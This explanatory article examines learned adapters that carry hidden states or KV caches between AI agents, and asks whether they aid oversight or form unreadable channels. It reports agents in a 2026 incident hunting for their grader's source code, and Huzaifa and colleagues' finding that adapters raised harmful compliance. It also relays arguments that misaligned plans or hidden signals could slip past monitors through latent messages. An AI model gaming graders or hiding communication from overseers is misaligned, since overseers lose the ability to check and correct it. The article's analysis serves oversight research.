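# Learned Adapters Between AI Agents: Inspection Point or Hidden Channel

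## Why agents exchange internal states, and what the adapter has to do with oversight

An AI agent is a language model set to work on a task, often alongside other agents with different roles. One agent might draw up a plan, a second carry it out and a third check the result. Agents usually communicate in ordinary text, but since about 2023 researchers have been testing an alternative in which one agent sends another the numbers its model computes internally. When the two agents run on different models, the receiving model cannot use those numbers until they are translated, often by a small trained network called an adapter. Some people who think about supervising AI systems see the adapter as a fixed place to inspect what agents send each other, while others see the messages passing through it as a code that nobody can read.

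### What an overseer gets from a text message

If a planning agent writes "fetch the sales table, then compute the monthly totals", and a second agent receives that sentence in its prompt, the overseer (the person or organisation responsible for checking what the agents do) can keep the sentence, read it, and search a million others like it for the word "password". The overseer can also place a program between the agents that holds back any message matching a rule. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of methods for replacing text, acknowledges that the written trace "doubles as an audit log and a debugging surface".

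A case from July 2026 illustrates the value of such a log. Hundreds of agents were sharing a text message board during a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR later had its own analysis agents tag the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the analysis agents marked 97 of them as looking for the source code of the program grading them, or for information about it. The analysis came after the damage, but it gave people an answer about what the agents were after.

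*Auditable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable. It defines accountability as the ability to determine whether an agent complied with the rules and who is responsible, auditability as the system property that makes this possible, and auditing as the work of reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Checking does not have to be slow. In the paper's tests, a layer that intercepted actions before they ran and kept tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

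### What agents can send instead

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a new list for each token, called a hidden state, which holds about 4,000 numbers in a mid-sized model. To write, the model converts its last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

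For every token it has processed, the model also saves two lists of numbers at each layer, a key and a value. When it works on a new token, it compares the current position with the saved keys and draws on the values belonging to the best matches. These saved keys and values are called the KV cache, and they let the model avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. A latent message consists of hidden states or KV cache entries that one agent sends to another without converting them to text.

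Agents send latent messages mainly for speed. With text, the sender has to produce its message one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process all of it again. Zou, Yang and colleagues avoid this work in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* with LatentMAS, which needs no training. They report inference at least four times faster than with text, 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer output tokens, and accuracy up to 14.6 per cent higher. Liu points out that a latent message saves time only if writing and rereading the text would have taken longer than setting up the transfer, sending the data, translating it and inserting it into the receiver. The time in transit is the size of the message divided by the bandwidth of the connection, and KV caches are large, so text can still be faster for a short prompt or on a slow network.

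Agents also exchange internal states because text loses detail. When a model picks a token, the text doesn't record the other candidates or how probable they were. A hidden state can nominally hold thousands of times more information than one token, though it's unclear how much of that capacity is used. *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) reports that agents lose information when they communicate in text, and measures the loss with a sparse autoencoder.

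Sparse autoencoders come up constantly in this subject, because they are one of the few ways of getting from a hidden state to something a person can name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a state $h$ and re-expresses it as a much longer list $z$, nearly all of whose entries are zero. It then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the original from the few entries that are active:

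$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are simple and fixed. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ so that $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$ while few entries of $z$ are active. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept, so that a state can be read as a list such as "French, a date, a refusal". As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers label a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most, or by pushing the model's state in the feature's direction and observing what changes.

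There is some reason to doubt the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes whether the method has recovered structure that is really in the model from whether a label correctly predicts when the feature will be active. Whether the feature is useful is a further question. For example, researchers have used features for language identity to tell languages apart, to steer a model into answering in a chosen language, and to improve multilingual search by removing language information from text representations. Success at one of these tasks does not establish that the feature is the mechanism the model itself uses.

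### Why different models need a translator

Two copies of one model can exchange states as they are, because the numbers mean the same thing in both. Most of the research is limited to this easier case. Twelve of the eighteen works in Liu's survey assume the same model at both ends.

A model whose states have 5,120 numbers cannot directly take in a state with 4,096 numbers from a different model. The two models may also differ in their number of layers, in how they split text into tokens and in how they mark positions. Even if the sizes match, each model develops its own way of laying out information during training, so the seven-hundredth number in one model's state has no particular relation to the seven-hundredth in another's. Even further training of the same model can shift the layout.

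*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the adapter matters. In the paper's system, Interlat, one agent plans and sends its last-layer hidden states through an adapter to a second agent, which acts in a simulated household. Both agents used versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the researchers trained the receiver as well as the adapter. The acting agent completed about 70 per cent of familiar tasks. An agent that received no message completed 62 per cent. When the researchers removed the adapter and sent the hidden states untranslated, the acting agent still produced fluent sentences but completed only 4 per cent.

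The usual arrangement between different models leaves both agents alone and trains only the part in the middle. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, write it like this. For a query $q$, the sender computes states $h_s(q)$, the adapter $f_\theta$ turns them into

$$z_\theta(q) = f_\theta(h_s(q)),$$

and the receiver generates its answer from $q$ and $z_\theta(q)$ together. Training changes only $\theta$, the adapter's own numbers. (They call the adapter a link; other papers say mapper, projector, fuser, translator or codec.)

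An adapter's training objective makes a large difference to oversight. Engineers can train an adapter to reproduce the state that the receiver would have computed from the same text, or they can train it end to end, scoring it only on whether the receiver's final output is good. The first method gives every message a known target, while end-to-end training allows any message that leads the receiver to a good output.

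### Inspection point or hidden channel

The argument that adapters could help oversight rests on how poorly agents exchange internal states without one. If a receiver cannot use a foreign model's states until an adapter has translated them, all such traffic passes through one known piece of software, which has an owner. If that owner is the platform the agents run on, the platform can record the adapter's inputs and outputs, compare them with normal traffic and replace a message that looks wrong.

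Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, come closest to this view. Their defender is a platform that "hosts or brokers interactions among agents". It can inspect selected latent messages, learn what normal looks like from harmless traffic, and intervene. For pairs of agents from different model families, their framework fits the adapter using only harmless interactions. They say the defender cannot count on capturing the states of every pair of agents at scale. They also warn that if oversight stops at the public transcript, the most informative channel may go unaudited.

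Messages between agents also cross at a defined point, where an auditor can run experiments on them. A single model's internal reasoning has no comparable point. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) presents an audit in which the auditor replaces one message with another and holds everything else fixed, including the receiver's own context, its weights and the way it picks tokens. If the output changes, the replacement caused the change. This method applies to latent messages with or without an adapter.

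One argument against using the adapter as an inspection point is that end-to-end training does not reward it for being readable, and there is no reason to expect readability as a by-product. Liu calls a latent channel "an opaque, high-privilege interface" and advises treating one that crosses a trust boundary like any other untrusted binary input, with checks on its origin and integrity and with text as a fallback. Liu adds that a message can still be harmful even if it arrives intact from a legitimate sender.

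Du and colleagues, who built one of these systems, acknowledge in their ethics statement that people could exploit latent communication to bypass safety mechanisms that work on language. They call the risk theoretical, say they neither trained nor tested on harmful instructions, and provide plots of the messages for transparency. Messages for different tasks form separate clusters in the plots, but a reader can't tell from them what any individual message means.

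There is also evidence that adapters can make a system less safe without anyone intending it. Huzaifa and colleagues trained adapters between small open models on harmless data and found that the combined systems complied with more harmful requests than the same agents did when communicating through text, even though the agents' weights had not changed. In systems whose adapters had been compromised, retraining only the adapters repaired much of the harm. Overseers can therefore change a system's behaviour through its adapters, whether or not anyone can read them.

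*Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong responding to LatentMAS, argues that when agents had to put their thoughts into text at each handover, they could pass on a misaligned plan only through steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking text. With latent messages, the post argues, a partial plan to act against human interests could pass between agents unseen, and perhaps grow worse with each handover. The post acknowledges that the plan might equally fade, and its author knows of no studies either way.

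The claim about steganography is too strong, since the agents on the July message board shared a plan in plain words. LatentMAS has no trained adapter, so there is no learned translator to inspect. The author counts the missing adapter as an extra danger because no training signal stabilizes the handover. End-to-end adapters raise the opposite concern, that the training signal shapes the private code, so the two concerns should not be combined as evidence for a single danger.

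In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asks AI companies to disclose whether their agents exchange latent messages, store shared memories in latent form or receive parts of each other's KV caches. Redwood thinks that latent communication between agents could quickly make monitoring much harder. It also proposes measuring how much serial computation a system can do without writing anything down, but acknowledges that this measure would be incomplete here, because sharing a KV cache may open a worrying channel while barely changing the result.

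Hardly anyone has debated the two views of the adapter directly. The arguments appear in the threat models, limitations sections and ethics statements of papers mostly about other topics. There has been more public debate about the related question of whether a single model should reason in a form that people cannot read, which researchers call neuralese. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes how that debate intensified in September 2026 over reports about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Hashim also points out that even written reasoning is an incomplete record of what happens inside a model, a limit that applies to text between agents too.

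One argument from that debate applies at least partly to adapters. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum essay, argues that such states are useful only for what they contain beyond the tokens, and that there is no bilingual text for learning to translate them. An adapter trained end to end has no such text either, but one fitted to match has something like it, because its training pairs the sender's state with the state the receiver would have computed from the same words.

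### The standard for a checking point

Computer security has long had a standard, called the reference monitor, for a component that people rely on to check everything. The original example is the part of an operating system that checks each attempt by a program to open a file and refuses the ones that break the rules. A reference monitor must meet three conditions. The system must invoke it on every attempt, the programs it checks must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify that it works.

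An adapter is not a reference monitor, because it translates every message it receives and blocks none. Whether it is a good place to put one depends partly on whether it is always invoked and how well it is protected from tampering. It mostly meets the first condition for latent messages between different models, but the same agents may also share text or files, and two copies of one model can exchange latent messages without it. The risk of tampering depends on who holds and trains the adapter, since anyone who can change its weights or training data can change how the whole system behaves.

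Some adapters are little more than one large matrix, far simpler than the models they connect. Even so, an engineer can verify every multiplication in such an adapter without knowing what the message means.

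## How an adapter translates one model's states for another

The simplest adapter is a single matrix, which engineers can calculate with a formula. More complex ones are neural networks with tens or hundreds of millions of trainable parameters. Some adapters turn hidden states into vectors that the receiver takes as input in place of words, and others rewrite the receiver's KV cache layer by layer. An adapter usually connects one pair of models in one direction, although some designs send every model's states through a shared space.

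### Matrices calculated from paired states

To build a one-matrix adapter, engineers run the same texts through both models and save the states. Call the sender's states $X$, with one row per token, and the receiver's states for the same tokens $Y$. The adapter is a matrix $W$ that brings $XW$ close to $Y$. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, picks the $W$ with the smallest squared error plus a small penalty on large entries:

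$$W^* = \arg\min_W \|XW-Y\|_F^2+\lambda\|W\|_F^2=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. Many of the sender's numbers nearly duplicate each other, so without the penalty $\lambda$, small random variations in the data could produce huge entries in $W$.

Orthogonal Procrustes is stricter. It allows only rotations and reflections, which leave every distance and angle between states as it was:

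$$Q^*=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=UV^\top,\qquad\text{where } X^\top Y=UDV^\top$$

The singular value decomposition $UDV^\top$ splits $X^\top Y$ into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. The Procrustes method keeps only the two rotations.

Suppose each model's states have only two numbers, and the engineers have saved two tokens. The sender's states are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the receiver's states for the same tokens are (0, 2) and (−3, 0). The receiver's layout is the sender's after a quarter turn, with the second token's state stretched to three times its length. (Real fits usually subtract each model's average state first, which this example skips.) Both methods start from these products:

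$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\-3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Ridge regression with $\lambda=0.01$ gives

$$W^*=\begin{pmatrix}0&4/4.01\\-3/1.01&0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0&0.998\\-2.970&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which sends the two tokens to (0, 1.995) and (−2.970, 0), almost exactly where they should be. A heavier penalty of $\lambda=1$ would shrink them to (0, 1.6) and (−1.5, 0). For Procrustes, the decomposition is

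$$X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^*=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the tokens land on (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Both directions are right, but the second state has a third of its proper length. In exchange, the two tokens stay 2.24 apart, as they were in the sender, whereas ridge regression moves them to 3.58 apart, close to the receiver's own 3.61. If the stretch is really part of how the receiver lays out information, ridge regression translates better. If it is an accident of too few examples, Procrustes is safer.

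Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, used ridge regression to translate KV caches between models of different sizes from the same family. Each layer of a model keeps its keys and values in several sets, called heads. For every head in every receiver layer, the researchers fitted one matrix for keys and one for values, using the sender layers that best predicted that layer as input. Models also rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, so the adapter undoes the sender's rotation, applies the matrix and rotates the result the way the receiver would. Ridge regression calculates the matrices from a formula, so the researchers needed no gradual training and only 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. The adapters are still large, with between 1.0 and 3.4 billion numbers, because there are so many heads.

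Results vary widely between pairs. When the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were translated for a 32-billion one, the receiver kept 97.6 per cent of the accuracy it had when it read the text itself. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, it kept 72.8 per cent on average, but only 18.2 per cent on school mathematics problems. Two pairs from the Ministral family kept 42 and 44 per cent. The share of the receiver's states that the map explained didn't predict which pairs would work. Heo and colleagues found that the location of the errors mattered more than their size, because a receiver's attention is sensitive to errors in some directions and barely affected by errors in others.

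*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies Procrustes to hidden states instead. The sender first writes its message as ordinary text, and the system keeps the final-layer hidden states of the last 64 tokens. It also looks up the embeddings of those tokens, the vectors a model uses to represent words at its input. The system centres both sets of vectors, rescales them so that each direction has a similar spread (whitening), and calculates the rotation that best aligns the hidden states with the embeddings.

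The system then scales each translated vector to the length of a typical embedding, because final-layer states in Qwen3-4B are on average about 140 times as long as embeddings. Next, it moves the vector 30 per cent of the way towards the embedding of the nearest real token. The receiver gets the 64 resulting vectors at the start of its prompt and processes them like words.

Across four models, StateBridge scored 2.4 to 2.9 points higher on average than the best alternative, which was either text or LatentMAS's KV cache transfer. When the researchers replaced Procrustes with ridge regression on Qwen3-4B, average accuracy fell from 82.4 to 74.9 per cent, and with random vectors it fell to 48.8. In every run, all the agents were copies of one model. A rotation matrix is square, so the current method needs two models with states of the same size, and Peng and colleagues leave connecting different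 models to future work.

The StateBridge paper explains the weakness of ridge regression with a proof. When the fit uses only 64 states, each with thousands of numbers, ridge regression can only output combinations of the 64 token embeddings. With the penalty near zero, it outputs the embeddings themselves, so the receiver gets only the text. The same limit applies to StateBridge's own rotation, though the paper doesn't mention this. Whitening 64 points in a space that large puts them at nearly equal distances in both sets, and a rotation can then lay one set exactly on the other. If the fit uses a single message's 64 states, as in the paper's equations, whatever the receiver gets beyond the text depends on a small constant (0.001) that keeps the whitening from being exact. The paper's accuracy results stand either way, but this weakens its explanation for them.

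### Trained projections into the receiver's input

Interlat, Du and colleagues' household system, uses a trained adapter. While the planning agent writes its plan, the system saves the last-layer hidden state for each token, often dozens to hundreds in all. The adapter passes these states through a self-attention layer, where each state can draw on every other state in the message, and then through a projection that rescales them for the receiver. The system places the output between two special marker tokens in the acting agent's prompt, where a written plan would otherwise go.

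The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_S\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}+\lambda_A\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The task loss is a standard one that falls as the acting agent gives the correct response a higher probability. The separation loss rewards the agent for responding differently to messages from other tasks, which stops it from ignoring messages. The alignment loss keeps its predictions close to those a model makes from the written plan. Du and colleagues also introduced the agent to the messages gradually by replacing a random share of each one with the embeddings of the plan's words. Without that step, success on familiar tasks fell from 70 to 33 per cent.

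In one test, a Qwen model sent messages to an acting agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama agent completed about 71 per cent of both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, compared with 64 and 58 per cent respectively for a Llama agent without messages. This is one of the few results for two unrelated models, but the researchers trained the Llama model as well as the adapter. The Llama model may therefore have learned to do some of the translation itself, and inspecting the adapter would not reveal that part.

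Huzaifa and colleagues left both models alone, so in their systems the adapter does all the translating. One of their adapters connects Llama-3.2-3B, whose states have 3,072 numbers, to Qwen2.5-3B, whose states have 2,048. It first normalises the incoming state, which puts its numbers on a standard scale. A matrix then expands the state to 4,096 numbers, a simple curved function (GELU) bends the result, and another matrix compresses it to 2,048. Alongside this path runs a shortcut, a matrix that goes straight from 3,072 numbers to 2,048. The adapter adds the outputs of the two paths and normalises the sum. Each matrix has one weight for every pair of input and output numbers, plus one offset per output, and each normalisation has two numbers per entry:

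| Part of the adapter | Calculation | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the input | 2 × 3,072 | 6,144 |
| Expanding matrix | 3,072 × 4,096 + 4,096 | 12,587,008 |
| Compressing matrix | 4,096 × 2,048 + 2,048 | 8,390,656 |
| Shortcut matrix | 3,072 × 2,048 + 2,048 | 6,293,504 |
| Normalising the output | 2 × 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 27,281,408 |

The total matches the 27.3 million that Huzaifa and colleagues report and is less than one per cent of either model's size. They trained the adapter on 1,904 mathematical examples. The two agents solved 65.3 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems with the adapter, compared with 51.5 per cent when they communicated in text.

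Each step transfers at most 80 states, and the adapter translates them one at a time. An auditor can therefore pair every translated vector with the one sender state it came from. The auditor can't do this with Interlat, because each output vector of its self-attention layer can depend on the whole message.

### Translating the KV cache

An adapter that works on the KV cache has more to get right, because the receiver reads its cache at every layer. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that when the receiver was given the other model's cache untranslated, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to roughly the level of guessing for nearly every pair. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which still answered about 83.5 per cent of a set of science questions correctly when given a cache from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When the larger model was given the smaller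 one's cache, it answered 39.2 per cent correctly.

The best-known adapter for caches is Cache-to-Cache (Fu, Min et al., 2025). Both models read the same question, so each has its own cache for it, and the adapter uses the sender's cache to improve the receiver's. The system first has to match entries in the two caches. If the models split the text into different tokens, it matches each receiver token with the sender token that covers most of the same characters. It pairs the models' last layers first, then works backward until the shallower model has no layers left.

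For each pair of layers, a small network then takes in both caches side by side and calculates a correction. It weights the correction separately for each head, and a gate, which training pushes towards fully open or fully closed, decides whether that layer gets a correction at all. Finally, the adapter adds the correction to what the receiver already had:

$$C'_n = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\; C^{S}_{G(n)}\big)$$

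Here $C_n$ is the receiver's cache at layer $n$, $C^S_{G(n)}$ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and $F_n$ is the network with its weights and gate. The addition is essential. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with a projection of the sender's, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Adding a correction instead raised accuracy to 44.9 per cent, and including the gates raised it to 48.0 per cent.

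Fu and colleagues report that Cache-to-Cache is 6.4 to 14.2 per cent more accurate than the individual models. Compared with having the models communicate in text, it is about 3.1 to 5.4 per cent more accurate, with an average speed-up of 2.5 times. In one timed comparison, text took 1,596 milliseconds per question, mostly because the sender had to write 80 tokens. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the translation.

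Most of that gain comes from training the adapter on 500,000 general examples and letting the receiver use its own cache a second time, rather than from another model's knowledge. The receiver in the main experiments, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 37.0 per cent on its own, 48.0 per cent with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, and 46.4 per cent with a second copy of itself as the sender. The adapter had 478 million parameters, compared with the receiver's 596 million.

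*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) shrinks this adapter. Cache-to-Cache translates keys and values through separate networks at full width. Latent Cache Flow joins both models' keys and values into one vector per token, compresses that to 128 numbers, processes them, and expands the result into corrections for the receiver's keys and values. This takes 19.4 million parameters for the same pair of small Qwen models. The researchers then removed the corrections at all but nine of the receiver's 28 layers, which would leave an inspector nine layers to watch for this pair. The reduced adapter takes up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for Cache-to-Cache, and its weighted accuracy was still slightly higher, at 31.3 per cent against 29.1.

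Both designs so far need the two models to read the same text, which agents with different jobs rarely do. An extension, LCF-X, drops that requirement. It divides the sender's text into passages and summarises each as one key and one value per head. It then combines these into a single summary of the whole text, which stays the same size however long the text is. The adapter uses this summary to correct the receiver's cache at every position.

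Rossi and colleagues tested LCF-X by giving two copies of Qwen3-0.6B five paragraphs each, with one of the two facts needed for the answer in each set. LCF-X got 25.3 per cent of the answers exactly right, compared with 20.5 per cent for the best text version, and produced its first word in 48 milliseconds instead of 410. But a single receiver that read all ten paragraphs got only 16.8 per cent. Training on this kind of question had evidently improved the receiver's answers regardless of what the sender sent, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of training from that of communication. Because both models were copies of the same small model, the test also doesn't show whether LCF-X can translate between different ones.

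### Fitted to match or trained end to end

To check whether a message is what it should be, an overseer needs something to compare it with. Whether such a reference exists depends on how the engineers trained the adapter.

For an adapter fitted to match, let $h_s(x)$ be the states the sender computes from a text $x$, and $h_r(x)$ the states the receiver would compute from it. Training looks for the adapter settings $\theta$ that minimise the average distance between the translation and the receiver's version:

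$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\|f_\theta(h_s(x))-h_r(x)\big\|^2$$

An adapter trained end to end learns from questions $q$ with known answers $y$. Training makes the right answer as likely as possible when the receiver gets the question and the translated message:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,y)}\big[-\log p_r\big(y\mid q,\,f_\theta(h_s(q))\big)\big]$$

The receiver's own states $h_r$ do not appear in this formula. Suppose the sender writes that the capital of Australia is Canberra. A fitted adapter has to deliver something close to the states the receiver would have computed from that sentence, while an end-to-end adapter can deliver any numbers that make the receiver answer "Canberra", including numbers that no sentence would produce.

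Researchers can also train adapters to match states across unrelated model families. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, did so for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their adapter contains several translators and picks which to use for each token. Part of the training loss penalises differences between the receiver's hidden states when it runs on the translated cache and when it reads the text itself. The translated caches had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the receiver's own, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The receivers kept 95 per cent of their accuracy on questions with fixed answers.

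It is also possible to match the receiver's predictions instead of its states. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, calculate their maps with a formula and then train them further to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_r(\cdot\mid C_r)\;\|\;p_r(\cdot\mid\hat C_r)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the receiver's predictions when it uses its own cache $C_r$ with its predictions when it uses the translated cache $\hat C_r$. Training requires no correct answers because the target is the receiver's own predictions with $C_r$. The translated cache can drift away from $C_r$ during this training as long as the predictions agree.

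| Adapter | What the fit or training compares | What an overseer can compare a message with |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge mapper of Heo and colleagues | Translated cache with the receiver's own cache | The receiver's own cache for the same text |
| StateBridge | Rotated states with the embeddings of the same tokens | Those embeddings |
| Maps of Kvedaras and Rasymas | Caches first, then predictions | The receiver's cache and predictions for the same text |
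| Interlat | Responses, plus predictions from the written plan | Predictions from the written plan |
| Adapter of Huzaifa and colleagues, Cache-to-Cache, Latent Cache Flow | Responses | No target for the message |

For a fitted adapter, an overseer who has the sender's text can run that text through the receiver and compare the result with what the adapter delivered. The overseer can learn how large the difference normally is from harmless traffic. A much larger difference could mean that someone has changed the adapter or the message, or that the message contains something the text doesn't. If the difference is normal, the text is a reasonable record of what the receiver got, and the overseer can read and search it like any other log. The researchers who built these adapters used such comparisons to measure quality, but the procedure for catching tampering would be the same.

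The check has limits. In the best pair Heo and colleagues tested, the map explained 79 per cent of the variation in the receiver's keys and 65 per cent in its values. The rest is ordinary error, and a small hidden signal could pass for part of it. A good average match can also hide the loss of exact details. In one direction Kvedaras and Rasymas tested, the receiver recalled a six-digit access code from the translated cache only 9 per cent of the time. When they also gave the adapter the identity of each token, recall rose to 99 per cent. They pair practical tests with their KL measure, which alone would have hidden a failure in another experiment.

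Similarity scores need the same caution. Lee and colleagues tested a simple projection from Llama that produced caches with a similarity of 0.77 to Gemma's own and 0.74 to Qwen's. Gemma kept about 76 per cent of its accuracy with these caches, but Qwen kept only 59 per cent.

Checking also takes time, because the receiver has to read the text that the adapter was meant to let it skip. For one pair of models and a 32,000-token conversation, Kvedaras and Rasymas measured 6.8 seconds for the receiver to reread the text and 0.2 seconds to switch to a translated cache. An overseer would therefore probably check only a random sample of messages.

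With an end-to-end adapter, an overseer can still check that nobody has changed its weights, and can recompute a message from the sender's states to confirm that the adapter produced it. Running the sender's text through the receiver and comparing the result with the message no longer helps, because the adapter was not trained to make the two similar, so a large difference may be normal. The overseer can also look for messages that differ from past traffic, but this only shows that a message is unusual.

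Interlat is a partial exception, because its alignment loss lets the overseer check the acting agent's behaviour, though not the message, against the written plan. Huzaifa and colleagues state an objective that scores only the final answer, but they mention that their training data also included intermediate supervision for each arrangement of agents, so their adapters may be another partial exception.

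One reason to accept the loss of this check is that an adapter that perfectly matched the receiver's own version of the text would give the receiver only what it could have worked out by reading. That would save time, which was Heo and colleagues' only goal, but it wouldn't deliver the alternatives and degrees of confidence that a sender's text leaves out. Those are much of the appeal of latent messages, and an adapter can pass them on only by departing from the receiver's own version of the text. As the adapter adds more, the text becomes a less useful record of what it sent.

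Even a fitted adapter's output can't be checked against a reference when the sender's states never corresponded to any text. In LatentMAS, and in a compressed version of Interlat, the sender feeds its last hidden state back into itself as the next input instead of choosing a word at each step. An adapter fitted on ordinary text would still convert the resulting states, but there is no sentence to run through the receiver for comparison. The adapter's accuracy on text is also a poor guide to its accuracy here, because it has never translated states like these.

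Designers have reason to move in this direction because it is faster. Du and colleagues cut the time Interlat needs to produce a message from 9.2 seconds to 0.2 by training the sender to compose eight states without writing anything. The acting agent still completed 66 per cent of familiar tasks.

LCF-X lacks a reference for another reason. An overseer can read the sender's paragraphs and run them through the receiver, but the receiver would produce a key and a value for every token, not the single summary that LCF-X sends.

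## Which messages have to pass through an adapter

Comparing a message with a reference only helps if the message goes through an adapter, and many messages don't. In computer security, a reference monitor is the component that checks every request. An overseer who wants the adapter to serve as one also has to protect it from tampering and verify how it works.

### Messages that need no translation

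The agents in LatentMAS, all copies of one model, exchange KV caches without an adapter. Some closely related models can do without one too. *Think Before You Speak* introduces CacheFuse, a method for pairs of models whose caches have the same shape. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers, and at each layer both keep eight sets of keys and values with 128 numbers per entry. Both models read the question, and CacheFuse takes a weighted average of their caches:

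$$C_{\text{fused}}=\theta\,C_{\text{sender}}+(1-\theta)\,C_{\text{receiver}}$$

The only setting is $\theta$, which is the same for every layer. With $\theta=0.5$, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 86.6 per cent of one set of science questions correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent on its own and 85.0 per cent for the larger model on its own. Other pairs gained less or were more sensitive to $\theta$. The 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 52.7 to 61.1 per cent on another set of questions when 20 per cent of the average came from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but fell to 30.0 per cent when the share was 60 per cent. Larger models never gained more than one percentage point from a smaller model's cache.

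An overseer who watched only the trained adapters would miss this traffic. A language model can't place its cache in another model's memory by itself, so the program that runs the agents does it. Because that program handles every latent message, including those that need no translation, a check there would cover more traffic than a check at the adapter.

More messages between newer models may have to pass through adapters, because the models' caches no longer have a common form. Kvedaras and Rasymas point out that some models now compress each token's keys and values at a layer into 512 numbers, plus 64 for its position. Other models have layers that keep only a fixed-size summary, which they update as they read, rather than a record of each token. CacheFuse could not average the caches of even two models from the Kimi family, because one has 27 layers of the compressed kind, while the other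 has seven of those and 20 that keep only a summary.

Text is the larger gap because it doesn't pass through an adapter. According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed multi-agent systems coordinate exclusively through natural language. If that is right, adapters handle none of the traffic in today's products. Engineers who add latent messages to such a system will probably keep the text, and an agent can still pass information by writing a file that another agent opens later. A check at the adapter can therefore only supplement checks on text, files and tools.

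### One adapter per pair or a shared format

With a separate adapter for each direction between each pair, $N$ models need $N(N-1)$ adapters, which is 90 for ten models. The alternative is a shared format, with one adapter per model for translating into it and one for translating out:

| Number of models | One adapter per directed pair | Two adapters per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
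| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 100 |

Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, built a shared format for KV caches that has no layers of its own. An adapter blends all the sender's layers into one long vector per token, and the receiver's adapter rebuilds as many layers as the receiver has. This let a model with 16 layers send its cache to one with four. The models were versions of Gemma-2 with 100 to 400 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and each adapter was about a quarter of the size of its model.

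To train the adapters, the researchers had one model read the start of a text and another predict the rest from the translated cache. They scored only the predictions, so the training didn't specify what the shared format should look like. When they also penalised differences from the receiver's own cache, the predictions got worse for the same amount of training data.

The researchers then added a fourth model to a group of three. They trained its adapters using only two of the existing models and left the other adapters unchanged. The new model could exchange caches with the third model almost as well, although no training had covered that pair. The researchers conclude that caches from different models are "reasonably indistinguishable" once they are in the shared format.

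Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, deliver messages through the part of a model that takes in pictures. A model that accepts images turns each one into a run of vectors and places them among the vectors for words. Vision Wormhole supplies a dummy image and changes its vectors to carry the message, in these steps:

1. The sender thinks for a set number of steps without writing words, as in LatentMAS.
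2. An encoder condenses these states into 1,026 vectors of 512 numbers each, however long the sender's thinking was.
3. A matrix and an offset convert the vectors into the format of one model that the engineers have chosen as the reference.
4. Another matrix and offset convert them into the receiver's format.
5. The receiver's decoder turns them into changes to the image vectors.

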